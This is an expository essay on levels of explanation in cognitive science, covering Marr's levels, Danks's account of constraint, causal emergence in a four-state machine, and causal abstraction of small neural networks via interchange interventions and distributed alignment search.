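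Other pairs of models fit together better. Peter Dayan and Sham Kakade developed a Bayesian theory of conditioning and a neural network that approximates its answers. The network closely resembles a later version of Rescorla-Wagner that also adjusts the strengths of absent causes. Gershman found a similar match for a theory of animal learning that its supporters present as an alternative to association. In that theory, animals estimate how often food arrives during a tone and compare this with the background rate. He showed that an algorithm very like Rescorla-Wagner can estimate those rates, and that the two accounts differ mainly in how the animal turns what it has learned into a response.

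Some theories do compete, however. *Constructing Causal Stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the view that people predict events by building mental models of their causes with the view that they learn simple mappings. Both views concern what people learn, so they are hard to reconcile by assigning them to different levels of explanation.

### What the equations leave open

Whether two models compete therefore depends on what their supporters claim about them. Danks identifies three kinds of claim that a set of equations leaves open.

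Realism is about which parts of a model are claimed to exist. Someone whose model answers 4 to 2 + 2 may claim only that people give the same answer, or also that people have something in their heads that stands for 2 and a process that gets from there to 4. Danks separates representations, which store information, from processes, which use or change it. Either could be real without the other. If a person's concept of a dog is a real representation, then how well they pick out dogs should be related to how well they guess the features of a dog they can't fully see, since both tasks use the same concept. If the process of learning concepts is real, it should work the same way for dogs and for cats.

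Some evidence supports realism about causal representations. *Unifying the Mind* (Danks, 2014) describes experiments by Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer in which people who had only observed a causal system could correctly judge what would happen if someone intervened on it. In everyday life, a dark room suggests that the light switch is off, but not if you have just smashed the bulb. A person who makes both judgements seems to be using the same causal knowledge for both. A simple associative strength between switch and light would not support both judgements, because it doesn't record which is the cause.

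People can also be realists about only part of a model. According to Danks, most supporters of Rescorla-Wagner think the strengths and updates are real but treat the prediction as a calculating device. This view may be less common in animal research. Gershman notes that researchers usually assume an animal responds more strongly when the prediction is higher, which would be odd if nothing in the animal corresponded to the prediction.

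Approximation is about what a model is meant to leave out. Suppose a model of addition predicts that people will answer 93 to 76 + 17, and someone answers 83. A supporter could accept this as evidence against the model, or could reply that the person was distracted and that the model was never meant to cover distraction. The model's equations don't determine which reply is right. Forgetting to carry the 1 would give 83, so we should expect a theory of the carrying procedure to explain the error more than we should expect it of a theory of what people are trying to compute.

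This is related to the traditional distinction between competence theories, which describe what people are capable of, ignoring lapses of attention and limits on memory, and performance theories, which describe what people actually do. Danks treats these as two points on a longer scale, since a theory could include limits on memory but leave out distraction. In the early 1990s, David Shanks and a group led by Eric Melz disagreed over a model based on ΔP, partly because Shanks took it to cover every causal judgement, while Melz's group applied it only to the judgements people eventually settle on. In the tank experiment, ΔP was zero when camouflage made no difference, but people blamed the camouflage at first. Those early ratings count against the model if it covers every judgement, but are irrelevant if it covers only the settled ones.

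Optimality is about whether people's behaviour is supposed to be the best available, and if so, for which task and compared with which alternatives. A claim of optimality, combined with evidence of pressure towards the best behaviour, can explain why people behave as they do. It also implies that people who learned in a different environment should behave differently. In the Bayesian model of the tank ratings, the early blame for harmless camouflage came from Danks and colleagues' built-in assumption that effects rarely occur without a visible cause. Anyone who says that this blame is optimal therefore needs to show that people learned about causes in a world where the assumption is roughly true.

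### Two identical models

According to Danks, Marr's levels force these three claims to vary together:

| Marr's level | Realism | Approximation | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | weak, especially about processes | loose | strong |
| Implementational | strong | close | weak |

His counterexample is a pair of theories, M1 and M2, with identical equations. Supporters of both take no position on what happens in people's heads. Supporters of M1 say that its ratings are the ones people should give, while supporters of M2 say only that people do give them. M1 is an ordinary computational-level theory, but M2 isn't, because it doesn't explain why people give these ratings. M2 isn't at the algorithmic level either, because it describes no representations or steps, and it isn't at the implementation level, because it doesn't describe the brain.

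The two theories describe the ratings in equal detail, so neither is at a higher level of abstraction. But if another way of rating the camouflage turned out to be more accurate, M1 would be false and M2 could still be true.

In his 2014 book, Danks adds the example of rational process models. These are meant to describe the steps people actually carry out, and their supporters also argue that the steps solve the problem well. They combine the strong realism of the implementational level with the optimality of the computational level. Danks's own theory doesn't fit Marr's scheme either. He thinks people store much of their knowledge in something like diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, but he takes almost no position on the processes that use them.

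### Constraint instead of reduction

Discussions of levels often raise the question of whether a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one, which roughly means that the lower-level theory is a finer-grained version of it. The main alternative is autonomy, the view that theories about the brain need to match a psychological theory in almost nothing except the behaviour they predict.

Danks rejects both autonomy and reduction as general accounts of how theories at different levels relate. Suppose people make decisions by storing separate estimates of how likely an outcome is and how much they want it. A neuroscientist who accepts this has a reason to look for two separate things in the brain, but autonomy can't explain why. Reduction requires two reasonably complete theories, one at a lower level than the other, but researchers often have only isolated findings, such as a link between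 two variables.

Danks proposes constraint as a more general relation. One theory constrains another with respect to truth if a change in someone's belief in the first should rationally change their belief in the second, assuming they understand all the implications. He considered defining this with probabilities, but that would require a complete list of possible theories, and scientists keep inventing new ones.

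Reduction is a special case. If a psychological theory reduces to a neural theory under certain conditions, anyone who accepts the neural theory and accepts that those conditions hold should also accept the psychological theory. The psychological theory can also rule out neural theories that it couldn't reduce to.

Rescorla-Wagner and ΔP show how theories at different levels can constrain each other. ΔP is the higher-level description because it leaves out the path that judgements take. Under standard conditions, the Rescorla-Wagner learning rule settles at ΔP, so if people follow the rule, their settled judgements must match ΔP. If people's judgements settle at 67 when ΔP predicts 50, that counts against both theories. If they settle at 50, that rules out every learning rule that settles somewhere else, but it doesn't show that Rescorla-Wagner is true unless it is the only rule left.

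Two theories can also constrain each other when neither is a finer-grained version of the other. A theory of learning might explain how people learn that a virus causes a fever, and a theory of concepts might explain how they use causal knowledge to decide whether a patient has flu. If both assume that people store causal knowledge as diagrams with arrows, evidence for one should increase our confidence in the other.

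Danks calls his account programmatic, and it is much less informative than a successful reduction. If two theories constrain each other, evidence for one is relevant to the other. A reduction also explains how the facts described by the higher-level theory come about. The theories of flu and fever might constrain each other strongly without either explaining why the other is true.

### Are there only three dimensions?

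The three dimensions are logically separate, and Danks's objection to Marr requires only that. In practice, a choice on one often limits what is plausible on another. Exact Bayesian learning requires evaluating every combination of possible causes. With ten of them, each of which might cause the effect, prevent it or do nothing, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, without counting differences in their strengths. It is hard to believe that people carry out this calculation step by step. A realist about the process will probably have to accept a weaker claim of optimality and a method that requires less computation.

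The dimensions also depend on each other when researchers test a theory. If a process is real, it should work similarly across cases, other things being equal. Choosing which things must be equal means choosing what the theory leaves out. Likewise, a claim that people make the best use of limited memory depends on the limit being real.

The list is probably incomplete. In his 2014 book, Danks wrote that there are at least three dimensions, and he also described another way theories differ, from specific models that make exact predictions to general frameworks, such as the idea that the mind works by manipulating symbols. Kersten and colleagues ask whether levels are meant to describe the mind or guide research, which overlaps with realism but concerns the purpose of the whole scheme. The list also omits grain, since two researchers could be equally realist, one about single neurons and the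 other about whole brain areas. It omits context too. Rescorla-Wagner has essentially the same form as a standard rule for training simple neural networks, so the equations alone don't determine whether the strengths belong to a person or a machine.

### In defence of Marr

In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the levels as three kinds of analysis that answer different questions. Their main example of the computational level is a group of brain cells that helps control the eyes. The cells convert signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position by integration, which means adding up the velocity over time. For example, an eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second moves 2 degrees. Integration is what the cells compute, and it is the right calculation because an eye's change of position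 is its velocity added up over time. A system that multiplied the signals instead would send the eye to the wrong place.

The algorithmic level contributes principles of organisation that work in many materials. For instance, two parts that suppress each other can form a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and stays on until the input has fallen much lower. Biologists have found this arrangement in networks of genes. A list of the parts would not explain the switch unless it also described how they are connected. Some of the switch's behaviour also depends on the details of the parts, so the implementational level is needed too.

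Bechtel and Shagrir also think that the levels constrain each other. Knowing what information the environment provides limits the algorithms that could use it, and knowing what neurons can do rules out other algorithms. Cooper and Peebles (2015) go further and argue that purely Bayesian and purely neural accounts can't explain cognition adequately without close links to the algorithmic level. Marr's scheme is therefore compatible with Danks's idea of constraint, even though his levels can't represent every theory involved.

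Defenders of Marr have two possible replies to the example of M1 and M2. One is to read the computational level as mainly specifying the mathematical function that a system computes, a view that Bechtel and Shagrir attribute to the philosopher Frances Egan. On that reading, M2 belongs at the computational level just as much as M1 does. But the level then no longer has to explain why the function is appropriate. In *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel consider that explanation essential to Marr's idea and widely overlooked.

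The other reply is to keep the "why" and treat M2 as half of a computational-level theory, since it describes what people compute but leaves open why they compute it. This seems fair to Marr, and the eye example suggests that Danks ties the level too closely to optimality. Integration suits the task because it matches how eyes move, and we can show this without comparing it with every other way of controlling them. Marr did say that what a system computes is optimal in some sense. But Bechtel and Shagrir distinguish his aim of finding the function a system really computes from that of Bayesians who start with the function it should compute and assume that people come close.

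If the levels are sets of questions, a theory can answer some of them and not others, and M2 is no longer a problem. Placing a theory at the computational level then doesn't show whether its supporters think people's judgements are optimal or merely predictable. They have to state that separately, as Danks recommends.

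## A four-state machine and its coarser descriptions

Each description sits above the one it simplifies, but this does not always produce a single hierarchy. In the chess example, neither the view by files nor the view by ranks simplifies the other. Since neither view is much help in predicting the next move, a defender of the single hierarchy could reply that only descriptions good enough to predict something count as levels, and that those do form a single hierarchy. A machine with four states is a good test of this reply because it has few enough descriptions to check them all.

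At each step, if the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3, it is equally likely to go to any of those three states, including the one it is in. If it is in state 4, it stays there.

### Descriptions that predict themselves

Suppose a coarser description records only whether the machine is in the group {1,2,3} or the group {4}. The machine always stays in the same group from one step to the next, so someone who knows only the group can predict the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state.

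The groups {1,2} and {3,4} don't work as well. The machine has a two-thirds chance of moving to {1,2} from state 3 but no chance from state 4, and someone who knows only that it is in {3,4} can't tell which probability applies. A longer record helps, though anyone who knows the exact state can still predict better. If the machine started in a random state and has been in {3,4} for three observations in a row, it has a 90% chance of being in state 4.

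*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls a description informationally closed if its past predicts its future as well as the system's full detail does. The paper compares such descriptions to software. When a program runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on what each electron in the transistors is doing.

Another of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. Each step picks one molecule at random and, with a fixed probability, moves it to the other chamber. Forty molecules can be arranged in over a trillion ways, but the number of molecules in the left chamber has only 41 possible values. The current number is enough to calculate the probabilities for the next one, because the chance of picking a molecule on the left depends only on how many are there.

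Some researchers build this property into the definition of a level. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), a coarse description is an emergent level only if it is informationally closed. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, applies a similar test to the sciences and adds that ordering them by scale is not clear-cut. Fluid dynamics, for example, is part of physics but deals with sizes and timescales similar to those in biology.

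### All fifteen groupings

Four states can be grouped in 15 ways:

| Number of groups | Number of groupings | Example | How many predict themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | {1} {2} {3} {4} | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | {1,2} {3} {4} | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | {1,2,3} {4} | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | {1,2,3,4} | 1 |

By List's definition, {1,2,3} {4} is higher than {1,2} {3} {4}, because it merges two groups and splits none. A grouping with fewer groups is not always higher. For example, {1,2} {3,4} has fewer groups than {1,3} {2} {4}, but it separates 1 from 3, so neither is higher than the other. The 15 groupings therefore form a partial order, as Jansma and Hoel (2025) note in *Engineering Emergence*. The number of groupings grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 4,140 for eight.

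In six of the 15 descriptions, knowing the machine's current group is enough to predict its next one. Five of these keep state 4 separate, and the other puts every state in one group. The one-group description is always right, but it predicts only that the machine will be in one of its four states, so predicting the next group isn't enough to make a description useful.

Even these six groupings do not form a single hierarchy, since neither {1,2} {3} {4} nor {1,3} {2} {4} is coarser than the other. The difference between them hardly matters, because states 1, 2 and 3 have the same future and telling them apart never improves a prediction. Rosas and colleagues deal with such cases by merging histories that lead to the same predictions. Five of the six groupings then reduce to the same two-state machine, and the one-group description reduces to a one-state machine. These two machines do form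 a single hierarchy. The same method stops two exact copies of one process from counting as two different levels, and it treats pure noise as no computation.

The method does not always put a system's descriptions in a single hierarchy. Suppose a machine stores two bits, so its states are 00, 01, 10 and 11. At each step the left bit has a 10% chance of flipping and the right bit independently has a 25% chance. If we group the states by the left bit, the current group is enough to determine the probabilities of the next group, because the left bit has a 90% chance of staying the same whatever the right bit is. Grouping by the right bit works for the same reason. Neither grouping is coarser than the other, since only the first puts 00 and 01 together and only the second puts 00 and 10 together. Merging states with the same future changes nothing here, because each of the four states gives different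 probabilities for what happens next.

Two descriptions can each be enough to predict their own next value without either being finer or coarser than the other, even when they don't describe separate parts of the machine. Suppose we group the states by whether the two bits match. Whatever state the machine is in, there is a 30% chance that it will move to the other group at the next step, so the current group is all we need to predict the next one. This third grouping is neither finer nor coarser than either of the first two. A defender might object that the first two have no order only because this is really two machines side by side, but that doesn't explain the third, since matching depends on both bits.

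Some systems do have several levels in a single order. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker that moves at random around a network of tightly linked clusters, for example two clusters of 10 points and three of 20. The walker can be described by its exact position, by the cluster it is in, or by the size of that cluster. These descriptions run from finest to coarsest, and each predicts itself.

Rosas and colleagues show that existing algorithms for simplifying random processes can find groupings of states in which the current group predicts the next, using only the probabilities of moving between states. For a small machine with known probabilities, this is a counterexample to McClamrock's claim that researchers need to know what groups are for before they can find them. The result may not extend to a processor like the 6502, which has far more states, since its accumulator alone has 256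 possible values.

### Effective information

So far, a coarser description has at best predicted its own future as well as the full detail does. The neuroscientist Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, makes a stronger claim, that a coarser description can be a better causal account than the detailed one. He measures this with effective information. An experimenter sets the machine to each of its states equally often and observes the next state. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state provides about which state the experimenter chose:

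effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once the chosen state is known

In the detailed description of Hoel's four-state machine, all four states are equally likely to come next before we know which state the experimenter chose, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the experimenter chose 1, 2 or 3, three next states remain possible, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the experimenter chose 4, no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

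When the states are grouped as {1,2,3} and {4}, the experimenter chooses each group equally often. Both groups are then equally likely to come next, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the chosen group removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase like this causal emergence.

He explains it by comparing the machine to a noisy communication line. Suppose a sender transmits twelve binary digits by setting the machine's state and letting a receiver observe the next one. With four states, each step can stand for two digits, so the message takes six steps, but the receiver can't tell whether the sender chose state 1, 2 or 3. Grouping the states into two works like an error-correcting code, because the message then takes twelve steps but arrives without errors.

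The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, takes the claim to be that a large system can contain causal information that doesn't reduce to causal information about its parts. Here, that means choosing a group determines the next group more reliably than choosing a state determines the next state. It doesn't mean that the groups act on the states, or that the detailed description misses anything that happens. Anyone who knows how the states behave can work out how the groups behave.

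Hoel (2025) gives a more familiar example in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. A thermostat reads 20°C because of the temperature of the room. The exact positions of the air particles would also predict the reading, but they are not necessary, since many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

### How often to choose each state

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that these results depend on how often the experimenter chooses each state, which is not a fact about the machine. Choosing the two groups equally often means choosing state 4 half of the time and each of the other states one sixth of the time. The table shows what happens when both descriptions use the same proportions:

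| How often the experimenter chooses each state | Detailed description | Groups {1,2,3} and {4} |
|---|---|---|
| one quarter of the time each | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 4 half of the time, the others one sixth each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The whole difference between 0.81 and 1 comes from changing the proportions. The same is true of such gains in general, because a grouping can never carry more information than the full description when the proportions are the same.

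Hoel acknowledged that moving to a coarser description "warps" the proportions, and he treated that as the source of the gain. Jansma and Hoel defend the choice with the example of a light switch. To find out what it does, people compare up with down and don't count the arrangements of atoms that make up each position. This seems right for a light switch, because people set it to one of two positions. It is less convincing for a system whose inputs arrive in other proportions. Eberhardt and Lee say that the proportions in which a real system receives its inputs have to be found by observation.

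They also show that the measure can favour groups whose members behave differently. One of their machines has three states and moves between them with these probabilities:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping states 1 and 2 raises the effective information slightly, from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. But setting the machine to {1,2} is ambiguous, because the chance of moving to state 3 is 20% from state 1 and 10% from state 2. Hoel's method averages these to 15%, which is wrong for both states. Eberhardt and Lee compare this to total cholesterol, which combines two substances that can affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which one goes up.

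They then change the first row to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. States 1 and 2 now have the same 10% chance of moving to state 3, so the current group predicts the next group as well as the exact state does. Yet effective information is now higher for the detailed description, at 0.761 bits against 0.758 for the grouping. Before the change, the grouping had the higher effective information but did not predict itself. The two tests of a good level can therefore give opposite results.

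The preferred level can also depend on how often someone observes the machine. For another three-state machine, Eberhardt and Lee found that effective information favours a two-group description when observations are one step apart, and the full detail when they are two steps apart. If the current group alone determines the probabilities of the next group, as with {1,2,3} and {4} in the four-state machine, it also determines the probabilities of the group any number of steps later.

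Eberhardt and Lee would use only the probabilities of each effect given each intervention, and leave out how often the interventions happen. They would also group causes separately from effects. Predicting exactly where a football will cross the goal line requires a detailed description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether to dive left or right can use a coarse one. On this approach, the right level for describing a cause depends on which effect someone wants to explain.

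### More than one higher level

The original theory picked out only the description with the most effective information, which is a problem for a theory of levels. Hoel accepts this in his 2025 paper, which replaces the single best description with a path of increasingly coarse ones. One of its scores divides a description's effective information by the maximum possible for that number of states. For the four-state machine, the score is 0.41 for the fully detailed description, 0.58 for {1,2} {3} {4}, and 1 for {1,2,3} {4}. Each coarser description scores higher than the one before it, so both count as contributing something.

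The path could instead have gone through {1,3} {2} {4} or {2,3} {1} {4}, which also score 0.58. Jansma and Hoel extended the method to cover every path at once, keeping each description that scores higher than all the finer descriptions below it. For the four-state machine, this keeps the fully detailed description at the bottom, three groupings in the middle that are not ordered relative to one another, and {1,2,3} {4} at the top. They call the result an emergent hierarchy, but it is only a partial order. In their five-state example, the method keeps five of the 52 possible groupings.

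Jansma and Hoel say that causal emergence no longer depends on any particular choice of proportions, and this is true of the four-state machine. If the experimenter chooses all four states equally often, grouping the states still raises the score from 0.41 to 0.81. But both descriptions carry 0.81 bits. The score doubles because the maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two groups. This is good evidence that the grouped description is more efficient, but much weaker evidence that the higher level does extra causal work.

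Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, conclude that a coarser description is better only in a particular respect and for a particular grouping. When several respects matter, the comparison usually gives only a partial order. One of their examples reduces a polygon with 81 corners to one with 9, which improves one measure of symmetry and worsens another. So there may be no single ranking of a system's descriptions, either by how much detail they leave out or by how good they are.

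### Marr's levels as groupings

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, apply coarse-graining to Marr's levels, using the example of sorting a list of names. The implementational level includes every physical detail, such as whether a laptop or a person with index cards does the sorting. The algorithmic level groups all the implementations that follow the same procedure, such as bubble sort or merge sort. The computational level groups all the procedures that turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The physical details fix the procedure and the procedure fixes the outputs, so the three levels form a single hierarchy.

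This makes part of Marr's scheme precise and gives a simple explanation of multiple realisability. Many implementations share an algorithm because the algorithmic level groups them by definition.

However, the coarser descriptions of the four-state machine group the states of a single machine, whereas the step from algorithm to function groups whole procedures, such as bubble sort and merge sort. This step is still a coarse-graining by List's definition, but the results about self-prediction don't apply to it, because bubble sort does not turn into merge sort at the next step.

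The three levels are also only one path through a much larger partial order. One could group sorting procedures by how many comparisons they need or by how much extra memory they use. Merge sort and heapsort (another standard method) need a similar number of comparisons for long lists, but merge sort normally uses much more memory. Bubble sort and heapsort both use very little extra memory, but bubble sort needs far more comparisons, so neither grouping is coarser than the other. Chandaria and colleagues accept that coarse-graining alone does not pick out a particular set of levels, and that the mathematics allows ten levels or a hundred. They choose levels by asking which ones existing theories depend on, and whether the next level up could express the same thing.

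The hierarchy also requires a narrow reading of the computational level. In Craver's example of logarithms, the same steps can subtract or divide, so a procedure doesn't fix which numbers its symbols stand for. It fixes the function only if the function maps symbols to symbols. Chandaria and colleagues describe the computational level as both the system's goal and its mapping from inputs to outputs, but only the mapping comes from grouping procedures together.

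### Can grouping states explain why?

Suppose two companies build the four-state machine. One sells it as a music player that picks one of three songs at random, and state 4 means the player has crashed. The other sells it as a security seal for parcels, in which states 1, 2 and 3 all mean the parcel is still closed. Opening the parcel forces the machine into state 4, where it stays.

Left alone, the two products behave identically. They have the same 15 groupings, the same six that predict themselves and the same effective information. But they were designed for almost opposite reasons. The music player is meant to move randomly between states 1, 2 and 3, and getting stuck in state 4 is a fault. The seal is meant to get stuck in state 4, and its random movement between the other states is irrelevant. The grouping {1,2,3} {4}, which has the most effective information, describes the seal well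 but leaves out which song the music player is playing. No grouping of the machine's states can explain why either company built it this way, because the groupings are the same for both products.

One could reply that the system should also include the parcels, the listeners and the companies. The two cases would then have different states, and some grouping of those states could preserve the difference. But McClamrock would call adding customers to the description a change of context, not a coarse-graining. The larger description could then be coarse-grained, for example to "people use this machine to detect opened parcels".

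That would state what the machine is for, but not why the design suits the job. The seal has to stay in state 4 because otherwise someone could open the parcel, wait for the machine to leave that state, and deliver it as if it were untouched. This reason depends on what would happen with a different design. On Danks's account, whether the design is also the best available is a separate question.

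## A network that judges whether two pairs match

Every coarser description of the four-state machine left something out. Two descriptions can also contain exactly the same information in different variables. Explanations of neural networks often both leave out information and change variables, and a matching task from psychology is simple enough to separate the two steps.

In this task, a person sees two pairs of objects and says whether the pairs show the same relation. Two circles match two squares, because the objects within each pair are the same. A circle and a star match a square and a triangle, because the objects within each pair differ. Two circles don't match a square and a triangle. David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and psychologists use it to test abstract thought because it involves a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational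 Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at it, but pigeons and other primates have not. Two-year-olds succeed only with the help of symbols. Some researchers took this to mean that the task requires a mind that manipulates symbols, and expected neural networks to fail on objects they hadn't seen before.

### One circuit and one network

The obvious algorithm performs the same test three times. The test gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ.

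- B1 compares the two objects in the first pair.
- B2 compares the two objects in the second pair.
- The answer compares B1 with B2.

If a circle is 0 and a square is 1, the input 0 1 1 1 means a circle and a square followed by two squares. B1 is 0, B2 is 1, and the answer is 0, meaning no match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small neural network with weights chosen by hand. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, followed by two layers of four neurons and one output. Every neuron replaces negative values with zero. The first layer computes a − b, b − a, c − d and d − c. At most one of the first two is above zero, so their sum, p, is the size of the difference within the first pair. Likewise, the sum of the other two, q, is the size of the difference within the second pair. The next layer computes p − q, q − p, p and q. The output neuron adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each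 of the others. An output of 0 means the pairs match, and anything above 0 means they don't.

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | match |
| 0 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 | −1.98, replaced by 0 | match |
| 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no match |

(The published paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which would give 1.98 for the second input and the wrong answer. The minus signs agree with the formula in a longer paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023).)

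If the inputs were always 0 or 1, the network would work without the 0.99 weights, because p and q are equal whenever the pairs match. The weights matter when other numbers stand for the objects. With p = 3 and q = 1, each pair contains two different objects, so the pairs should match, but p − q is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × (3 + 1) = 3.96 brings the total below zero, which gives the right answer. The network fails only when the objects differ in both pairs and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

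### When the circuit describes the network

The circuit has seven variables and the network has thirteen. The four inputs correspond directly, and an output of 0 in the network corresponds to an answer of 1 in the circuit. B1 corresponds to the first two neurons of the first layer, and is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 corresponds to the other two neurons in that layer in the same way. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second layer.

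The circuit and the network give the same answers, but many other circuits would too. Causal abstraction also requires them to respond in the same way to interventions. The definition uses two maps. One, τ, converts a state of the network into a state of the circuit. The other, ω, converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on the circuit. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

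τ(result of running the network with i) = result of running the circuit with ω(i)

Intervening on the network, running it and then converting the result gives the same state as converting the intervention first and then running the circuit.

Suppose the network is running on 0 1 1 1, for which its output means no match. We overwrite the first two neurons of the first layer with the values they have on 0 0 1 1, which are both 0. The second layer is then 0 0 0 0 and the output is 0, which means a match. In the circuit, this intervention sets B1 to 1. B2 is already 1, so the answer becomes 1. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, because it gives part of the system the value it would have had on a different input.

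The equation holds only for values that some input can produce. If we set the first two neurons to 1 and 1, they are equal, so B1 should be 1. But the network adds them to get p = 2. If the second pair is the same, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no match, while the circuit outputs 1. No input puts the network in this state, and *Causal Abstraction* leaves such states out of the map.

### Grouping and translation

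The step from this network to the circuit is a constructive abstraction. It sorts the network's variables into groups that don't overlap and computes each of the circuit's variables from its own group. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any constructive abstraction can be built from three operations, and this example uses all three. We ignore the second layer, merge two neurons into a single variable, and treat that variable's values (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same, since both mean that the objects differ. Merging neurons loses no detail by itself, but the other two operations do, so the circuit is at a higher level of abstraction than the network. For instance, the circuit doesn't record which of the two neurons was active.

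Translation is different, and Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate it with another circuit that solves the same task. Its variable D1 compares the first pair, as B1 does. A second variable, D2, takes all four inputs and gives 1 if the pairs match. The answer is a copy of D2, and D1 affects nothing. We can call this the four-way circuit and the original the pairwise circuit.

| First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | Answer |
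|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

D1 and D2 determine B1 and B2, since B1 equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. B1 and B2 also determine D1 and D2. Translating one circuit into the other therefore changes only the variables. Both circuits distinguish exactly the same states, so neither is at a higher level by List's definition.

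The translation also covers interventions, but an intervention that is simple in one circuit can be complicated in the other. Setting B1 to 0 is a single change in the pairwise circuit. The same effect in the four-way circuit requires setting D1 to 0 and giving D2 a new rule, so that it ignores the first pair and gives 1 when the objects in the second pair differ. (The operation the paper gives for this example actually sets B1 to 1.) Similarly, setting D1 to 0 is a single change in the four-way circuit and never affects the answer, but in the pairwise circuit it means setting B1 to 0 and adjusting B2 to whatever value keeps the answer the same.

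Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which translations avoid this problem. Suppose we divide a system's variables into blocks, one for each concept. A translation may change the variables inside a block in any reversible way, and may then move variables to new positions, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Such translations preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, while any other translation breaks at least one. Because D2 mixes information from both pairs, no grouping of D1 and D2 into separate blocks gives back B1 and B2. Some mixing is harmless in particular cases, though. If a concept depends only on whether two bits are equal, a translation can flip both bits whenever a bit in another block is 1 without changing whether they are equal.

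Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two steps to define when a system implements an algorithm. The system implements the algorithm if translating the system into new variables and then grouping those variables yields the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. The definition doesn't specify which translations to allow.

### Rotating a trained network

Training rarely produces a network as tidy as the one built by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a network of two hidden neurons that detects whether both of its inputs are 1. Its weights turn the point given by the two inputs through 20 degrees:

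- first neuron = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input
- second neuron = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network adds the values of the two neurons, subtracts 1.8, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. It is right for all four inputs. For (0, 1), the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the result is −1.20, so the network outputs no.

Each neuron contains some of each input. If the first neuron held only the first input, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would change the answer to yes. The copied value is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still no. But if we rotate the pair of neurons back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Copying the first of these coordinates and rotating forward again changes the answer to yes, as it should. The rotation is a translation that loses nothing and allows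 a grouping that wasn't possible before.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. Researchers first choose an algorithm to test, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and rotate the chosen layer's activations in both runs.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to a variable from one run into the other.
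3. Rotate back, finish the run, and compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the matching intervention.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The final score is the proportion of interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on the matching task, representing each object by random numbers. The networks solved it perfectly, even for objects that had not appeared in training. The table gives the best scores for the first hidden layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

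| What the layer might hold | Best group of neurons from a search | Nearest match without rotation | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| B1 only | 64% | 60% | 99% |
| which object came first | 50% | 46% | 52% |

None of the direct groupings of neurons tested came close to matching the pairwise circuit, but a rotation matched it perfectly. The search tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons, so it doesn't rule out other groups. The scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same examples that the search used. Still, the gap between 73% and 100% is large, and the low score for the first object's identity shows that a rotation can't make a layer match an arbitrary variable.

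The high scores for "B1 and B2" and "B1 only" are consistent. The "B1 only" algorithm computes B1 and then works out the rest in one step. It is the pairwise circuit with B2 left out, so it sits one level higher. We could also leave out B1 and keep B2. Neither of these smaller algorithms simplifies the other, so the descriptions of even this one network are only partially ordered.

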